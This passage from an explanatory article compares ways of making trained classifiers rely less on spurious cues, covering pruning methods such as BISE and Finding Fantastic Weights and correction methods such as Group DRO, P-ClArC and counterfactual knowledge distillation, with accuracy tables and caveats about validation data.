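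| Small photographs, type of distortion (agrees 99.5%) | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |
| Hair colour, gender | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| Toxic comments, mention of a sensitive attribute | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

The third column shows that deleting parts of a network can make it rely much less on a cue, even when the remaining weights stay the same. On the hair task, BISE removed 68% of the parameters and cut the computation by more than half. De Moura Matos and colleagues instead deleted the filters with the smallest weights from a digit network, also without fine-tuning, and accuracy on the balanced test never rose above that of the original network.

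Most of the gain in accuracy depends on the extra weight for exceptions. In the digit test with 99% agreement, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 91.1% without that weight. Removing the second term, which mainly pruned a few more parameters, lowered accuracy only to 96.0%.

Some of the best results also depend on using a balanced validation set to choose among the masks. Without one, worst-group accuracy on toxic comments was 67.9% instead of 80.4%. That is still better than the original, but a user whose validation data contain the same spurious link as the training data will probably get a result closer to 67.9%.

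A version of BISE that doesn't use cue labels trains a second network for one pass through the data and uses that network's predictions in place of the labels. It reached 87.5% on the hair task, although this is an average over the three best runs.

### Pruning cannot add a missing feature

BISE can succeed only if the original network has learned the real feature somewhere. Its predecessor, Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW), described in *Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024), shows this limit more clearly. FFW learns its mask on a separate balanced dataset, so the mask isn't chosen from data with too few exceptions to the spurious cue. When the background colour agreed with the digit in 99% of the original training pictures, FFW raised accuracy from 88.5% to 97.8%. When they agreed in 99.9% of the pictures, accuracy with FFW reached only 22.3%, because the original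 network had hardly learned to recognise the digits' shapes.

Stopping the original training early had the same effect. With 99% agreement, the best masked network was right 13% of the time after one pass through the training data and 46% after ten.

Balanced data can still make a large difference when the network already contains the useful feature. For the small photographs with 99.5% agreement, the version of FFW that removes whole neurons reached 52.0%, compared with 21.9% for BISE before fine-tuning. So the original network contained useful features, but BISE could not find them with only the biased training data.

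Removing a cue can also lower average accuracy. Nahon and colleagues tested FFW on digits with one background colour on the left and another on the right. The masked network was right 35 to 40% of the time whether or not the colours matched the digit, so it had largely stopped using them. But its average accuracy over the four combinations of matching and misleading colours fell from 58.9% to 36.4%. On the same task, BISE raised the average slightly, from 58.2% to 60.3%, but its network got only 7.7% of digits right when both colours were misleading.

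### Corrections that do not prune

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a trained network without pruning it:

- Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each combination of label and cue.
- Group DRO continues training the whole network, with more weight on the groups where it does worst.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with the cue from those without it, then removes that direction.
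- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the same direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters training pictures until the network changes its answer. A teacher then picks out those where the correct label has not changed, and the network trains on them with that label.

The first four need cue labels. The table averages the reported accuracies, with each combination of label and cue counting equally. The last two columns cover the five datasets for which SpRAy produced usable cue labels.

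| Method | Nine datasets, true cue labels | Five datasets, true cue labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (needs no cue labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD was the most consistent method, with the best result on six of the nine datasets. It did not help on one dataset of tissue images, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

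The comparison probably favours CFKD. Its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it reused training pictures, whereas its creators recommend retraining on new ones. For most datasets it had only 32 pictures, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, so there was little error to learn from. CFKD also needs a model that generates pictures and required the most computation, while the final fine-tuning for P-ClArC typically took one or two minutes.

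For the other methods, the main obstacle was the lack of reliable cue labels. These methods need labels both to correct the network and to choose the best corrected version, and most of the validation sets had only two pictures in each rare group. When Delzer and Bender corrected a hair-colour classifier with P-ClArC, removing the cue's direction at layer 1 looked best on the validation pictures, but removing it at layer 6 would have worked best on the test pictures. On the smiling faces, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels produced a version about as good as the best one with true labels, but a much worse one was chosen because of mislabelled validation pictures.

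The study included no pruning method. The closest method is P-ClArC, which removes a direction from the activations much as PCA-EGEM does, but finds it from cue labels instead of looking for directions that the user's pictures don't use. De Moura Matos and colleagues collected results from other papers, which allow a rough comparison. On toxic comments, BISE matched Group DRO at 80.4%. On hair colour, BISE reached 89.7%, compared with 85.4% for Group DRO and 91.4% for the best method that retrains the whole network.

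Those tests included many more exceptions. Even at 99.7% agreement, the 60,000 coloured digits include about 180 exceptions, while most of Delzer and Bender's training sets had eight in each rare group. It is unclear whether BISE would work with so few.
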